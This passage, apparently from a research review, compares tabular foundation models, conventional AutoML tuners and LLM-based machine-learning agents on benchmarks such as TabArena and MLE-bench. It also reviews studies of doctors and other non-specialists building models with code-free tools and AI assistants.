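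TabPFN-3.5 needs about two seconds per thousand rows to prepare and predict, compared with seven minutes for tuned LightGBM. But tree models predict faster once trained. Tuned CatBoost takes 0.04 seconds for a thousand rows, compared with 0.44 for TabPFN-3.5, which matters to a company that scores millions of transactions a day. TabPFN-3.5's free licence also excludes commercial use.

In November 2026, Qu and colleagues reported that Kumo Tabular had taken the lead on TabArena and seven other benchmarks. They released it under an open licence. Nearly all these rankings come from people with an interest in the outcome. All four researchers who maintained TabArena in June 2026 have since contributed to TabPFN-3.5 or Kumo Tabular. The code and results are public, which limits what a biased maintainer could do. Cheng and colleagues also ranked their own rival model only eleventh of 99 on the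 October leaderboard, behind both TabPFN-3.5 and Kumo Tabular.

TabArena covers only tables where a random split into training and test rows is appropriate. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) introduced a broader benchmark, BeyondArena, with 142 datasets of up to about a million training rows. In some, the test rows come from a later period than the training rows, and in others they come from groups the model has never seen, such as a new hospital. In June 2026, foundation models were clearly best on half of the datasets and level with the best conventional model on another fifth. Conventional models were clearly better on 42 datasets. When the causes were analysed together, only two were significant: having more than 100,000 training rows and predicting for unseen groups.

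This gap has narrowed quickly. By September, TabPFN-3.5 ranked first on BeyondArena overall and matched the best conventional models on later periods and new groups, provided the table had at most 100,000 rows. On larger tables, tuned and ensembled neural networks still did better. Kumo Tabular took first place in November, but an overall ranking doesn't show which model is best on the largest tables.

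The leads are also smaller on this harder benchmark. In the October results reported by Cheng and colleagues, the foundation model Causilo leads tuned and ensembled LightGBM by 370 points on TabArena, which means it wins 89% of the time, but by 179 points on BeyondArena, or 74%. A foundation model is now the obvious first thing to try for a phone company with 7,500 labelled customers, though a company with ten million would still do well to tune a conventional model.

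### What ready-made tables leave out

A benchmark starts from an already prepared table, and some of that preparation affects which model wins. Purucker and colleagues describe two people with the same records of card payments. Alice wants to find past frauds that investigators missed, so a random split imitates her task. Bob wants to stop new frauds as they happen, so he has to test on payments made later than those in his training data. If he uses a random split, his model will look better than it is. When the researchers deliberately used the wrong kind of split on two datasets with groups, the model rankings agreed only moderately with the correct ones, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.60, where 1 means identical order.

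Small decisions about columns can also change how models rank. In some of the tables, a column identifies the group that each row belongs to, such as the hospital. Purucker and colleagues removed this column so that models would not memorise groups that would never appear again. The rankings with and without the column had a correlation of 0.43. A user who follows the leaderboard but prepares the data differently may therefore pick the wrong model.

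The benchmarks also fix the measure of success. For two-class problems, both use ROC AUC, which measures how well a model ranks all customers and does not depend on a cut-off. Two models with the same ROC AUC can differ a lot at the top of the list, which is all that matters to the phone company's call centre. Elo counts a tiny win as much as a large one. Prior Labs traced most of the remaining error gap between its model and a competitor to two datasets on which both models already had a ROC AUC above 0.997, a difference too small for any business to notice.

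A benchmark also can't test whether its tables are in the right form. Four curators considered 1,128 datasets for BeyondArena and accepted 142. They worked out what each table was for, looked for anomalies, chose the split and, where necessary, built features by following the original task description or winning competition entries. This is much of what a data scientist does before tuning starts, but the benchmark's scores don't measure how well the software could do it. The curators also tried giving parts of this work to AI agents and report limited success.

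## Tests of AI agents that build whole models

A machine-learning agent starts from a written description of a task and a folder of files, and its language model has tools for reading those files, writing code and running it. AIDE, whose design many later agents follow, works roughly like this:

1. The language model reads the description, looks at the data and drafts a complete program, which prepares the data, trains a model, scores it on validation data and writes out predictions.
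2. The agent runs the program. If it crashes, the model reads the error message and repairs the code.
3. If it works, the agent records the validation score and adds the program to a tree, in which each branch is a revision of an earlier program.
4. The agent picks a promising program from the tree for the model to improve, or has it write a fresh draft.
5. When time runs out, the agent submits the predictions of the program with the best validation score.

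Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, show an agent's solution to a competition to predict whether a Reddit comment breaks a given rule. The test data include rules that never appear in the training data. The agent's program held out one rule at a time for validation, which imitates the unseen rules, whereas an automated tuner would have used whatever split its user chose.

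A tuner is also confined to the algorithms and settings that people listed in advance. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pro² Agent*, write the usual agent's problem as

$$m^{*} = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; h(m),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of all valid programs and $h(m)$ is the validation score of program $m$. This resembles the CASH formula, but the search space now includes new features, new network designs and other ways of splitting the data.

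*Beyond Solution-Centric Search* (Fu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this freedom mattered. An agent called Iris had to find and identify the characters on pages of old Japanese script. Its results were measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a program misses characters or reports wrong ones. Routine tuning raised the score from 0.629 to 0.661 and then stalled. Iris first attributed this to a weak model. It then inspected its own code and found a default limit of 100 detections per image, which cut off the fuller pages. Removing the limit raised the score to 0.817 without any retraining. In a second inspection, Iris found that the program was silently shrinking the images, and fixing that raised the score to 0.923. A tuner could have found the first fault only if somebody had listed the detection limit as a hyperparameter.

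The agent still keeps the program with the best validation score, so, like a tuner, it can choose one that scored well by luck. The simple bound from the theory section is too loose to be useful here. A program that compresses to five kilobytes is one of about 2<sup>40,000</sup> candidates, and for that many candidates the bound allows an error of more than 100 percentage points with 1,000 validation cases.

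### Medals on MLE-bench

The standard test for these agents is MLE-bench, which Chan and colleagues released in 2024. It consists of 75 past Kaggle competitions covering images, text, sound and tables. The benchmark splits each competition's original training data into a new training set and a hidden test set, then scores the agent's predictions on the hidden set. The agent gets credit for a bronze, silver or gold medal if its score would have earned one on the human leaderboard.

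| Agent | Language model | Hours per task | Any medal | Above human median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 17.1% | 29.4% |
| AIRA-dojo | o3 | 24 | 31.6% | 45.5% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 | 56.4% | 63.1% |
| AIBuildAI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 | 63.1% | 71.1% |
| Iris | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 64.9% | 76.0% |
| ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview | 24 | 70.2% | not reported |
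| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 24 | 70.7% | 84.0% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 48 | 76.0% | 84.0% |

The first five rows come from Fu and colleagues' comparison, published in August 2026. Researchers at Huawei reported the next result in *ScienceFlow* (2026), and Chen and colleagues, most of them at Google, reported the last two in November. Progress has been very fast, but the last few rows are too close to rank. One competition equals 1.3 percentage points, and the results for ScienceFlow and Pro² Agent at 24 hours differ by less than that. Pro² Agent won four more medals when given a second day, but it was run only once at each time limit. The order also depends on which medals are counted. Iris won gold in 39.1% of competitions and Pro² Agent in about 25%.

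Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026), in *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*, report a still higher medal rate, 80.0%, for an agent called PRAXIST. In their comparison, Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.8, won medals in 73.3% of the competitions, more than any specialised agent in the table managed in 24 hours. Its language-model bill was $38,370, or about $512 per competition, while PRAXIST's was $3,054, or $41 per competition. PRAXIST scores every attempt with an external evaluator, so its medal rate is comparable with the others only if that evaluator never used the hidden test labels.

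Newer models have not outscored an older one on the benchmark's easier part. In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested several on MLE-bench Lite, the 22 least complex competitions. GPT-5.6 Sol won medals in 77.3% of them, and GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 each won medals in 72.7%. Iris had reached 81.8% there with the older Claude Opus 4.6, but that was a single run, and one competition changes the score by 4.5 percentage points. Du and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on other Kaggle competitions and similar tasks, which raised its medal rate from 37.9% to 72.7%.

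### What a medal means

Medals are much harder to win in larger competitions. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) reports that gold required fifth place among 50 teams (the top 10%) in a contest on detecting insults, but 16th place among 3,330 (the top 0.5%) in a contest on telling icebergs from ships.

Some medal thresholds are also arbitrary. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a contest on spotting cactuses in aerial photographs, where 150 teams have a perfect score of 1.0. A submission scoring 0.99996 beats 87.7% of the leaderboard but wins no medal, although no user would notice the difference. Ranking agents by gold medals can also reverse their order by average placement. In the same study, the agent AIDE had twice the gold rate of another agent, Fusion, but Fusion produced valid submissions more often and placed about ten percentile points higher on average. For a company that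 needs one dependable model, average placement is probably the better guide.

*Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) points out that reaching a medal threshold on the benchmark is different from winning a medal in a live competition. The human entrants worked on a new problem with the methods of their day, while an agent in 2026 can use pretrained networks that did not exist in 2013, when one of the bird-song contests was held. The agent also has different test rows from the humans, because the benchmark makes its own split. The agent's developers may also have learned from the test set, since in *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* they could see the grades between rounds of development and let them influence later engineering.

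### How past competitions can leak

Winning teams on Kaggle often publish their code and explain how they won. Jin and colleagues distinguish several ways this can help an agent. The language model may have been trained on a winning solution, the agent may find one by searching the web while it works, or the agent's developers may have put one into a library of advice. Excluding a competition by name does not solve the problem, because entrants in a later contest in the same series may reuse the earlier winner's code. Such concerns are one reason the MLE-bench leaderboard has paused new submissions.

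Agents can benefit from knowledge of past competitions without cheating. Jin and colleagues collected advice from 148 competitions and gave it to an agent working on 12 others, after checking that none of the 148 could have been influenced by those 12. The agent's average normalised score rose by 123.9%. On an energy-forecasting task, every run with the advice beat the best run without it, even though none of the related competitions involved energy. Human competitors legitimately learn this way too. But if advice from other contests can more than double the score, the winning solution to the same contest would presumably help a great deal.

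Chen and colleagues' experiments also suggest that agents rely heavily on looking things up. On the 22 easier competitions, an agent that simply wrote code won medals with its first complete solution 12.1% of the time. An agent that first searched for relevant methods won them 28.8% of the time with the same language models. Pro² Agent combines such searches with tests of what limits performance on the task, and its first solutions won medals 57.6% of the time, before any revision based on scores. Neither study shows that leaks produced the medals, but a phone company's customer table has no published winning solution to find, so the company should expect somewhat worse results than the medal rates suggest.

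### What makes an agent work

Designers have given agents search trees, long-term memories and teams of specialised sub-agents, and they usually credit these additions for their results, often on weak evidence. When Fu and colleagues removed the actions that the agent Iris uses to investigate a problem without changing its solution, the medal rate fell from 66.7% to 60.0%, but this is a difference of one medal in 15 competitions, with one run each.

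Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested such additions more carefully in October by changing one thing at a time while keeping the language model, hardware and time limit the same. The largest improvement came from letting the model work directly with the files and run code. In the weaker setup used for comparison, the model received a summary of the data, wrote a whole program in one reply and got back only the error message if the program crashed.

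The choice among four search strategies made little difference. Over 24 hours, the researchers tried always revising the latest program, always revising the best one, balancing the two with a bandit rule, and starting over each time. Any two strategies differed by at most 2.7 percentile points on the human leaderboard, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 6.6 for the largest gap. One long session in which the model chose what to try next won more medals than any of the four.

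Extra agents did not help either. On 14 competitions, a single session won medals 55.7% of the time. The rate was 45.2% when the session was encouraged to delegate to sub-agents, and 52.4% when three sessions ran in parallel. It fell to 33.3% when the three could also message each other. The confidence intervals are wide, often seven points or more on either side, so the tests could have missed small benefits.

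Brilliantov and colleagues also measured how much agents lose by choosing the wrong program. When the agent started afresh each time, the submission with the best validation score placed 6.8 percentile points below the best submission it had made. In the single long session, the loss was only 1.9 points. The researchers think this is probably because the long session reuses one validation procedure, while an agent that starts again may create a new one, making its scores no longer comparable. Conventional tuners avoid this problem because they score every configuration by the same procedure.

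In 17 comparisons with four published agents, the single session matched or beat all of them except when both used a small model, Gemma 4 31B. With that model, one of the elaborate agents had a higher average, though the intervals overlapped. This may partly explain why the study's results differ from Chen and colleagues', since Pro² Agent leaves the coding to Gemini 3.5 Flash, a lightweight model that may benefit more from structure. With strong models, most of the improvement seems to come from the model itself, so results for a particular agent go out of date when a better model appears.

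### An agent and a tuner on the same task

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with conventional tuners, whereas MLE-bench compares them with people. The test comes from *autoresearch*, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a language model repeatedly edits the code that trains a much smaller one. The score is the average number of bits the small model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Karpathy's starting code scores about 0.991.

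Ferreira and colleagues extracted 14 hyperparameters from the training code automatically and set their ranges by hand. Every method then had 24 hours of training time on one graphics processor, at five minutes per trial, and ran three times with different random seeds. The nine methods fall into three groups:

- Four were classical: random search, SMAC, TPE, and CMA-ES, which draws new configurations from a bell-shaped cloud and moves and reshapes the cloud towards the better ones.
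- Four relied on a language model. Two were versions of LLAMBO, in which the model predicts how well untried configurations will do. In another, the model proposed values for the 14 hyperparameters directly, and in the last it could rewrite any of the training code.
- The hybrid, Centaur, ran CMA-ES but showed its internal state to a language model on 30% of trials. The model could replace the proposed configuration, and CMA-ES learned from the result either way.

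The main experiments used Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model. The researchers repeated the code-editing and hybrid methods with stronger ones, including Claude Opus 4.6.

| Method | Best score, mean ± standard deviation | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur, Qwen 27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
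| Code editing, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code editing, Qwen 27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, original design, Qwen 27B | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, later version, Qwen 27B | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Direct choice of 14 settings, Qwen 27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

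Language models did badly when they could only choose settings. LLAMBO kept proposing models too large to fit in memory, about as often as random search did, even though it had access to its earlier failures. The model that chose settings directly rarely ran out of memory, but it made only tiny changes and ended almost where it started.

The results do not support the conclusion by Ferreira and colleagues that even Opus 4.6, when editing code, "still falls short" of TPE. The gap between the two is 0.0002, while the standard deviations between seeds are 0.0019 and 0.0027, about ten times as large. With three runs each, the standard error of the difference is roughly 0.0019, so either method could easily come out ahead if the experiment were repeated. Changing the seed moved the CMA-ES score from 0.9741 in its best run to 0.9829 in its worst, a range that covers most of the top half of the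 table.

The same caution applies to the claim that Centaur needs only a tiny language model to beat every classical method. With a 0.8-billion-parameter model, Centaur scored 0.9766, again 0.0002 from TPE. Its result with Opus 4.6 is more convincing because the lead over TPE is 0.0029, a little over twice the standard error, but three runs are too few to be sure that Centaur is better.

In one successful trial, CMA-ES proposed processing 61 examples at a time, and the language model changed this to 64 because graphics processors work best with powers of two. The language model also switched to a pattern of attention (the mechanism by which the network relates words to each other) that used less memory. CMA-ES receives only scores, so it would have to find such improvements by trial and error. But giving the language model too much control was harmful, and Centaur's score worsened to 0.9902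 when the 27-billion-parameter model could intervene in 80% of trials.

The comparison also covers only one task, and each score is the best of several hundred validation results, which makes every method look somewhat better than it is. The timing excluded the language models' thinking time, which favours them. But people had prepared 14 hyperparameters and sensible ranges for TPE, and the language models could not look anything up, both of which favour TPE.

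Newer models may well change the result. Code editing improved from 0.9910 with the smallest model to 0.9814 with Qwen 27B and 0.9770 with Opus 4.6, though Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than Qwen. On PostTrainBench, where agents try to improve a language model by training it further, Chen and colleagues list average scores of 28.6 for Claude Opus 4.7, 34.1 for Opus 5 and 41.8 for Fable 5. Since Opus 4.6 already matched TPE, a similar improvement on *autoresearch* would put code editing ahead. But PostTrainBench doesn't include a classical tuner for comparison, and a better model could improve Centaur too.

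### New designs or better settings

An agent that can write any program may still spend its time adjusting learning rates. Li (2026) examined this in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, using 10,469 experiments that two agents based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran over 27 days. The task was to recognise collisions in dashcam videos. The agents chose a feature extractor (a pretrained network that turns each frame into numbers), an encoder that tracks those numbers over time, and training settings.

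Li's main result is that the design, meaning the combination of extractor and encoder, explained 94% of the variation in scores. The calculation sorts experiments into groups with the same design and computes

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g\,(\bar{y}_g - \bar{y})^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the score of experiment $i$, $\bar{y}$ is the average of all scores, and group $g$ has $n_g$ experiments with an average score of $\bar{y}_g$. The result is 1 if settings make no difference within a design and 0 if all designs have the same average score.

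Because $n_g$ appears in the formula, the share depends on how often the agents tried each design. When Li took ten experiments from every group, it fell from 94% to 50%. Most of the effect also came from one decision, the choice of extractor. Among experiments with the best extractor, V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5%.

More importantly, the percentage measures how much design matters for this task, not whether the agents invented anything. They mostly chose among six extractors, five encoders and four ways of pooling the results, which a conventional tuner can also do. They went beyond those options at least once, by joining the outputs of three extractors, but the best version of that idea came tenth. The change to the detection limit in the Japanese script task is a better example of something a tuner couldn't do, although it was a repair and not a new design.

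Li also reports that the agents reached an average precision of 0.985 within 50 experiments, compared with 0.965 for random search. The agents ran these experiments after the last bug fix, when they already had weeks of earlier results to learn from, while random search started from nothing. Both figures are higher than the 0.9245 Li gives for the best configuration of the whole campaign, so either Li measured them differently or one set is wrong. The size of the agents' advantage is therefore very uncertain.

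The campaign's mistakes may be its most useful evidence. For most of the 27 days, the software loaded the wrong data split and scored 8,730 experiments on contaminated test data. It also ignored the agents' choices of loss function and pooling method. The agents kept proposing and comparing configurations that the code was not running, until people found the faults. A language model repaired crashed programs at the first attempt in 52 of 64 cases, but a crash produces an error message, while the wrong data split produced only believable scores.

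### What the tests leave out

Like a conventional AutoML tool, an agent on MLE-bench receives its data, the outcome to predict and a measure of success. *Measuring Data Science Automation*, the 2025 survey, checks how far other tests go beyond this. It divides data science into 16 activities and marks which of them each test requires and which it actually scores. These are some of its findings for 19 tests of agents:

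| Activity | Tests that involve it | Tests that score it |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem and planning the project | 3 | 0 |
| Checking that the result meets the business's aims | 7 | 0 |
| Obtaining or generating data | 0 | 0 |
| Designing how data sources fit together | 1 | 1 |
| Turning results into products or services | 0 | 0 |

By contrast, 17 of the 19 involve building models. The survey's list has no separate entry for monitoring a model in use, though *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025) includes monitoring in the last stage of a project. For the phone company, the omitted steps range from defining "leaving" to noticing that the model has gone out of date.

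A few tests set vaguer tasks. InsightBench contains 100 tables with planted findings, such as a trend and its cause. The agent receives an open-ended request to analyse the data, and a language model judges how many of the findings the agent recovers. In BLADE, the agent answers research questions, such as whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Several analyses may be defensible, so BLADE compares the agent's choices with those of several experts. These tests are closer to a data scientist's work than a Kaggle contest is, but the agent still receives prepared tables and a topic chosen by someone else.

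The survey attributes the gaps partly to the difficulty of grading such steps. Karmaker and colleagues gave a similar reason why AutoML research neglects these steps. The survey recommends simulated workplaces where agents would have to collect data and deal with clients.

Three of the tests already include a simulated client. In IDA-Bench, a language model plays a user who knows the subject, answers questions and reveals useful facts over several rounds. This is cheap and repeatable, but the survey notes that the simulated user may have no good answer if the agent tries something the test's designers did not foresee. A real manager could ask a colleague or check the billing system, but could also misunderstand the agent's question or unknowingly approve a bad definition.

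## Experiments with domain experts and other non-specialists

The phone company's customer service manager could now build a model with a code-free tool, without a data scientist. Few experiments test whether such a manager would get a good result. In some, non-specialists do only one step of a project, and in others, people already trained in data science use a complete tool. The medical studies come closest to testing this because doctors build the models themselves, though often from images that other people collected and labelled.

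### Choosing what to predict

Bagrow (2020), in *Democratizing AI*, tested whether people without machine-learning training can choose the outcome and the columns that an AutoML tool needs. In August 2017, Bagrow paid 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, three dollars each to propose a prediction task. Each worker wrote one question whose answer a computer should predict and four questions whose answers might help predict it. Answers had to be numbers or true/false. The instructions avoided technical vocabulary and gave no example.

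Other workers then judged the proposals. One group compared them in pairs and picked the more important one in each. Another group estimated how many people would answer "true" to each of the true/false questions to be predicted. If nearly everybody gives the same answer, as with "Do you think running and having a good diet are healthy?", a model has little to learn.

Bagrow took the ten proposed tasks rated most important and the five that workers expected to have the most evenly split answers. About 200 people answered the questions in each task, and Bagrow trained a random forest on their answers. The control was the same kind of forest trained on shuffled data, which matched one person's answers with another person's outcome. A task counted as learnable if the forest trained on real data outperformed the one trained on shuffled data by more than two standard deviations.

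Four of the five evenly split tasks passed this test, but only two of the ten important ones did. So the workers could tell which questions would divide people, but four short answers were usually not enough to predict what they cared about. One of the important tasks failed because it asked for distances and volumes without naming units, and the answers varied wildly. A data scientist would probably have noticed the missing units before collecting 200 replies.

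Beating shuffled data is also an easy test to pass. One of the 50 proposals was to predict people's annual income from their hourly pay, hours per week and weeks per year. A model could learn this well, but multiplying the three numbers also gives the answer. Bagrow had no comparison group of experts, so the study can't show how many of a data scientist's proposals would have passed. The workers were not domain experts either. They wrote about politics, health and personal matters for a small fee, while the customer service manager has years of experience with one problem.

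A second experiment randomly assigned 90 new workers to see no example, an example about obesity or an example about savings. Raters judged 92% of the questions answerable when workers had seen an example and 82% when they had not. But the examples also changed what workers proposed. With the savings example, 60% of the questions called for a numerical answer, compared with 25% without an example. If an agent interviews a manager about what to predict, the examples it offers may likewise influence what the manager asks for.

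### Professionals and a beginner with AutoML tools

*AutoDS* (Wang, Andres and colleagues, 2021) reports a controlled experiment with a complete AutoML tool. The participants were 30 professional data scientists from an IT company, not novices. They had 3.5 years of experience on average, and only six rated themselves as beginners. Each had up to 30 minutes to build the best possible model for predicting heart disease from the records of 303 patients.

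The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to AutoDS, their own tool, and half to a notebook, an online document for writing and running code. The notebook contained skeleton code and listed five suggested algorithms.

| | AutoDS (15 people) | Notebook (15 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first results | 4.3 minutes | 15 minutes |
| People who made an error in the task | 0 | 7 |
| Average ROC AUC of the final model | 0.919 | 0.899 (8 people without errors) |

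The difference in errors is the more convincing result. Two notebook users had not split the data, so they scored their models on the rows they had trained them on. Others reported a different measure from the one in the instructions. AutoDS prevents both mistakes by splitting the data and displaying the right score automatically. If professionals in a hurry forget such basic steps, novices probably need this protection even more.

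The difference in model quality is harder to interpret. Excluding the seven people whose work had errors may understate the tool's advantage, because it removes some of the notebook group's worst work. But the dataset has only 303 patients. Even if all of them had served as test cases, the standard error of a ROC AUC near 0.9 would be about 0.02, as large as the gap between the groups. The AutoDS users also chose from almost the same few models, and 13 of the 15 submitted a random forest, so their results are far from independent.

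Seven AutoDS users edited the code the tool had generated. Two improved the score, two submitted slightly worse models and three abandoned their changes. On this clean, tabular dataset, data science expertise added little once the search had finished, so a doctor using the same tool might have done about as well. But the task left out most of a data scientist's work. Almost all the notebook users said that with more time they would have explored the data further and consulted domain experts.

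*A Neophyte With AutoML* (Bezrukavnikov and Linder, 2021) illustrates a beginner's experience by comparing three AutoML tools on data from a competition that Bezrukavnikov, then at a Moscow school, had recently entered. The task was to place bank clients in one of four age groups based on their spending. With 1,000 training rows, AutoGluon, one of the tools, classified about 59.7% of clients correctly, compared with about 58.6% for CatBoost with settings chosen by professional data scientists. With 250 or 500 rows, CatBoost beat all three tools.

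AutoGluon took 41 minutes to train on the 1,000 rows and TPOT took almost three hours, while CatBoost took about two minutes. Bezrukavnikov and Linder had also cleaned the data and added features before any of the tools ran. One beginner and one dataset cannot show how novices do in general, but these results fit the benchmarks, where a good algorithm with sensible settings was hard to beat.

### Doctors who build image classifiers

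Most experiments in which domain experts build the model come from medicine. In the best known, *Automated deep learning design for medical image classification by health-care professionals* (2019), Faes, Wagner and colleagues used Google's Cloud AutoML on five public collections of eye scans, images of skin lesions and chest X-rays. According to Health Imaging's *Non-experts can create AI to classify radiology images*, two physicians with no experience of deep learning built the models after ten hours of self-study.

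Faes and colleagues first tested the models on images from the same collections (internal validation). On tasks with two possible answers, sensitivity (the share of diseased cases a model finds) was 73% to 97%, and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears) was 67% to 100%. On tasks with several possible diagnoses, sensitivity fell as low as 38%. The researchers compared these figures with published results for models designed by experts, and found similar performance for all but one of the chest X-ray models. They concluded that the doctors' models could match expert designs only on the more elementary tasks.

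Faes and colleagues externally validated one of the five models, which they had trained to recognise skin lesions, by testing it on data from another source, a collection from Edinburgh. Its sensitivity was 49%, and only 52% of its positive findings were correct. Its AUPRC, which combines these two quantities over all cut-offs and equals 1 for a perfect model, was 0.47. The lowest AUPRC for any of the five models in internal validation was 0.57.

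The doctors' lack of training may not have caused this poor result. AUPRC tends to fall when a disease is rarer in the new data, and a model built by experts might have done just as badly on the Edinburgh images, but none was tested on them. Faes and colleagues note that the leading deep-learning studies may be too optimistic for the same reason. To separate the effect of the builder from that of the data, a trial would have to give doctors and data scientists the same training images and test both groups' models at the same new hospital.

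*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that clinicians built without writing code. It did about as well as an earlier model built by expert engineers. The external test used patients with many diseases of the fovea, the centre of the retina, so some loss of accuracy was to be expected. In *Code-free machine learning for classification of central nervous system histopathology images*, Jungo and Hewer (2023) used platforms from Google and Microsoft to tell gliomas, a type of brain tumour, from cancers that had spread to the brain. They tested the models on 288 images from 28 patients left out of training.

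| Study | Task | Internal result | Result on separate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faes and colleagues | Five image collections | AUPRC 0.57 to 1.00 | AUPRC 0.47, skin lesions only |
| Korot and colleagues | Sex from retinal photographs | 86.5% accuracy | 78.6% accuracy |
| Jungo and Hewer, Google | Type of brain tumour | 98.4% | 95% and 97% in two runs |
| Jungo and Hewer, Microsoft | Type of brain tumour | 96.9% | 98% |

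The brain-tumour models still performed well on samples from new patients, but this test was easier than the other two. The samples came from the same laboratory, and the researchers had scanned them on the same machine. Jungo and Hewer expect these restrictions to limit the models' use elsewhere.

*No-Code Platform-Based Deep-Learning Models for Prediction of Colorectal Polyp Histology* also reports consistent performance on several external sets of bowel images. Its code-free models were at least as accurate as models built by traditional methods, and the best code-free model was significantly better than the best traditional one. One code-free model took about three minutes to train. Jungo and Hewer also cite a comparison of six code-free platforms on eye images, in which published custom-built models were not systematically better.

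Many of the other published scores come only from internal tests. *Methodological Approaches to and Reported Performance of Applications of Automated Machine Learning*, a review of models that predict the risk of diabetes, found that only a few studies tested their models on external data, and that performance sometimes fell when they did. *Code-Free Automated Machine Learning for Referable Glaucoma Classification From Retinal Fundus Photographs* reports an average precision of 0.974, but only on held-out images from its own dataset.

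These studies support the claim that doctors can produce accurate image classifiers without writing code. However, the doctors were also researchers who knew to look for a second dataset, and staff at a busy clinic might accept the first score without doing so.

### Building models with an AI assistant

A language model can write the modelling code, so a non-specialist no longer needs a special platform. *Comparing manual vs. automated machine learning and deep learning models* tested this approach by predicting which elderly patients would die within a year of a hip fracture. The researchers asked ChatGPT's o3 model for a complete program and ran it unchanged to see whether this method could give clinicians a usable model and explain the results to them.

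But the request was a structured prompt that the researchers had designed to reproduce the method behind their own hand-built models, and they had also chosen the AutoML tool, TPOT. A clinician without training could not have written that prompt. The experiment therefore tests whether a language model can follow a data scientist's instructions, and it provides little evidence about novices.

*Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) observed people with a wider range of skills. In spring 2025, students on a data science course for product managers at an American university completed four assignments with Google's Gemini assistant. Some were engineers and others had degrees in non-technical subjects. They cleaned a dataset, explored it, did light machine learning and presented their findings. The benefits were uneven. The students also had lectures on each topic and a demonstration of the assistant,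 so they were better prepared than a manager who starts using one at work without training.

An assistant may also make it harder to learn the skills needed to check its work. *From More to Better* (2026), a paper on data science practice, warns that an analyst can now get a working database query without understanding the data or noticing when the result is misleading. It cites a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which AI assistance impaired developers' understanding of the concepts in an unfamiliar programming library they were learning, and their ability to read code and find faults in it.

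Those participants were developers, so the result may not carry over to the customer service manager, who was never going to learn the library and has less to lose. The manager would still need somebody else to read the code. *From More to Better* suggests that organisations review AI-generated analyses in group sessions, which would help junior data scientists learn to judge them.

### Using a finished model

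Domain experts may have more to contribute once a model exists. Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal (2020), in *Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities*, studied patent examination using an experiment and observational data. Patent examiners must find prior art, which is earlier documents showing that a claimed invention is not new. Machine learning can search for documents whose text resembles the application.

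Patent applicants have a reason to make this search difficult. An applicant might call a familiar kind of hinge a "rotational coupling element" and leave out the usual terms. Choudhury and colleagues call this problem input incompleteness. When it occurred, machine learning favoured documents with similar wording, and people needed domain expertise to find the most relevant ones. Skills specific to a particular generation of technology also mattered.

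The experiment supports the idea that domain expertise and machine learning complement each other, but the participants used a tool that somebody else had built. An examiner can read each document the search returns and reject the irrelevant ones. A person who builds a model, however, chooses the data, the labels and the way of testing. A mistake in any of these can affect every later prediction, and looking at a single prediction will rarely reveal it.

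Patent examiners can also check the output immediately, which many users of prediction models cannot do. If the phone company's model predicts that a customer will leave within ninety days, the manager may have a hunch but has to wait three months to find out whether the prediction was right. The patent results are therefore most relevant to work where an expert can recognise a wrong answer on sight, such as reading a scan.

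### Knowing whether to trust a model

Participants in the AutoDS experiment also rated, on a five-point scale, how confident they would be in their model if they had to deploy it. AutoDS users averaged 2.4 and notebook users 3.3, although the AutoDS models had scored higher. The notebook average includes the seven people who had made errors. Wang and colleagues suggest that the effort of writing a model's code may have made people more confident in it.

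The AutoDS users' doubts may have been reasonable. One was unsure about the features the tool had created, and half an hour with 303 patients' records is a weak basis for using a model in a hospital. Their trust in automated tools in general rose from 2.7 before the session to 3.5 after it, and all 15 wanted to use AutoDS in their daily work. They could also inspect the code behind a model, and seven did. A domain expert who can't read code has to rely much more on the reported score.

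Knowledge of the subject can expose some faults that a model's score doesn't show. Jungo and Hewer trained a model to distinguish lung from liver using a few images of each, and it appeared accurate. But it classified a small piece of liver on an empty background as lung. It had apparently learned to tell the tissues apart by how much of the picture they covered. Adding a few images of liver next to empty space solved the problem. A pathologist is well placed to think of such a test, because it requires knowing how real samples vary.

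Other faults have nothing to do with the subject matter. To check the platforms' scores, Jungo and Hewer took 500 images of the same type of tumour from 51 patients and sorted them by whether the laboratory's case number was odd or even. Since the case number has no connection with the tissue, accuracy should have been about 50%, but Google's platform reported 80.8% and Microsoft's 78%.

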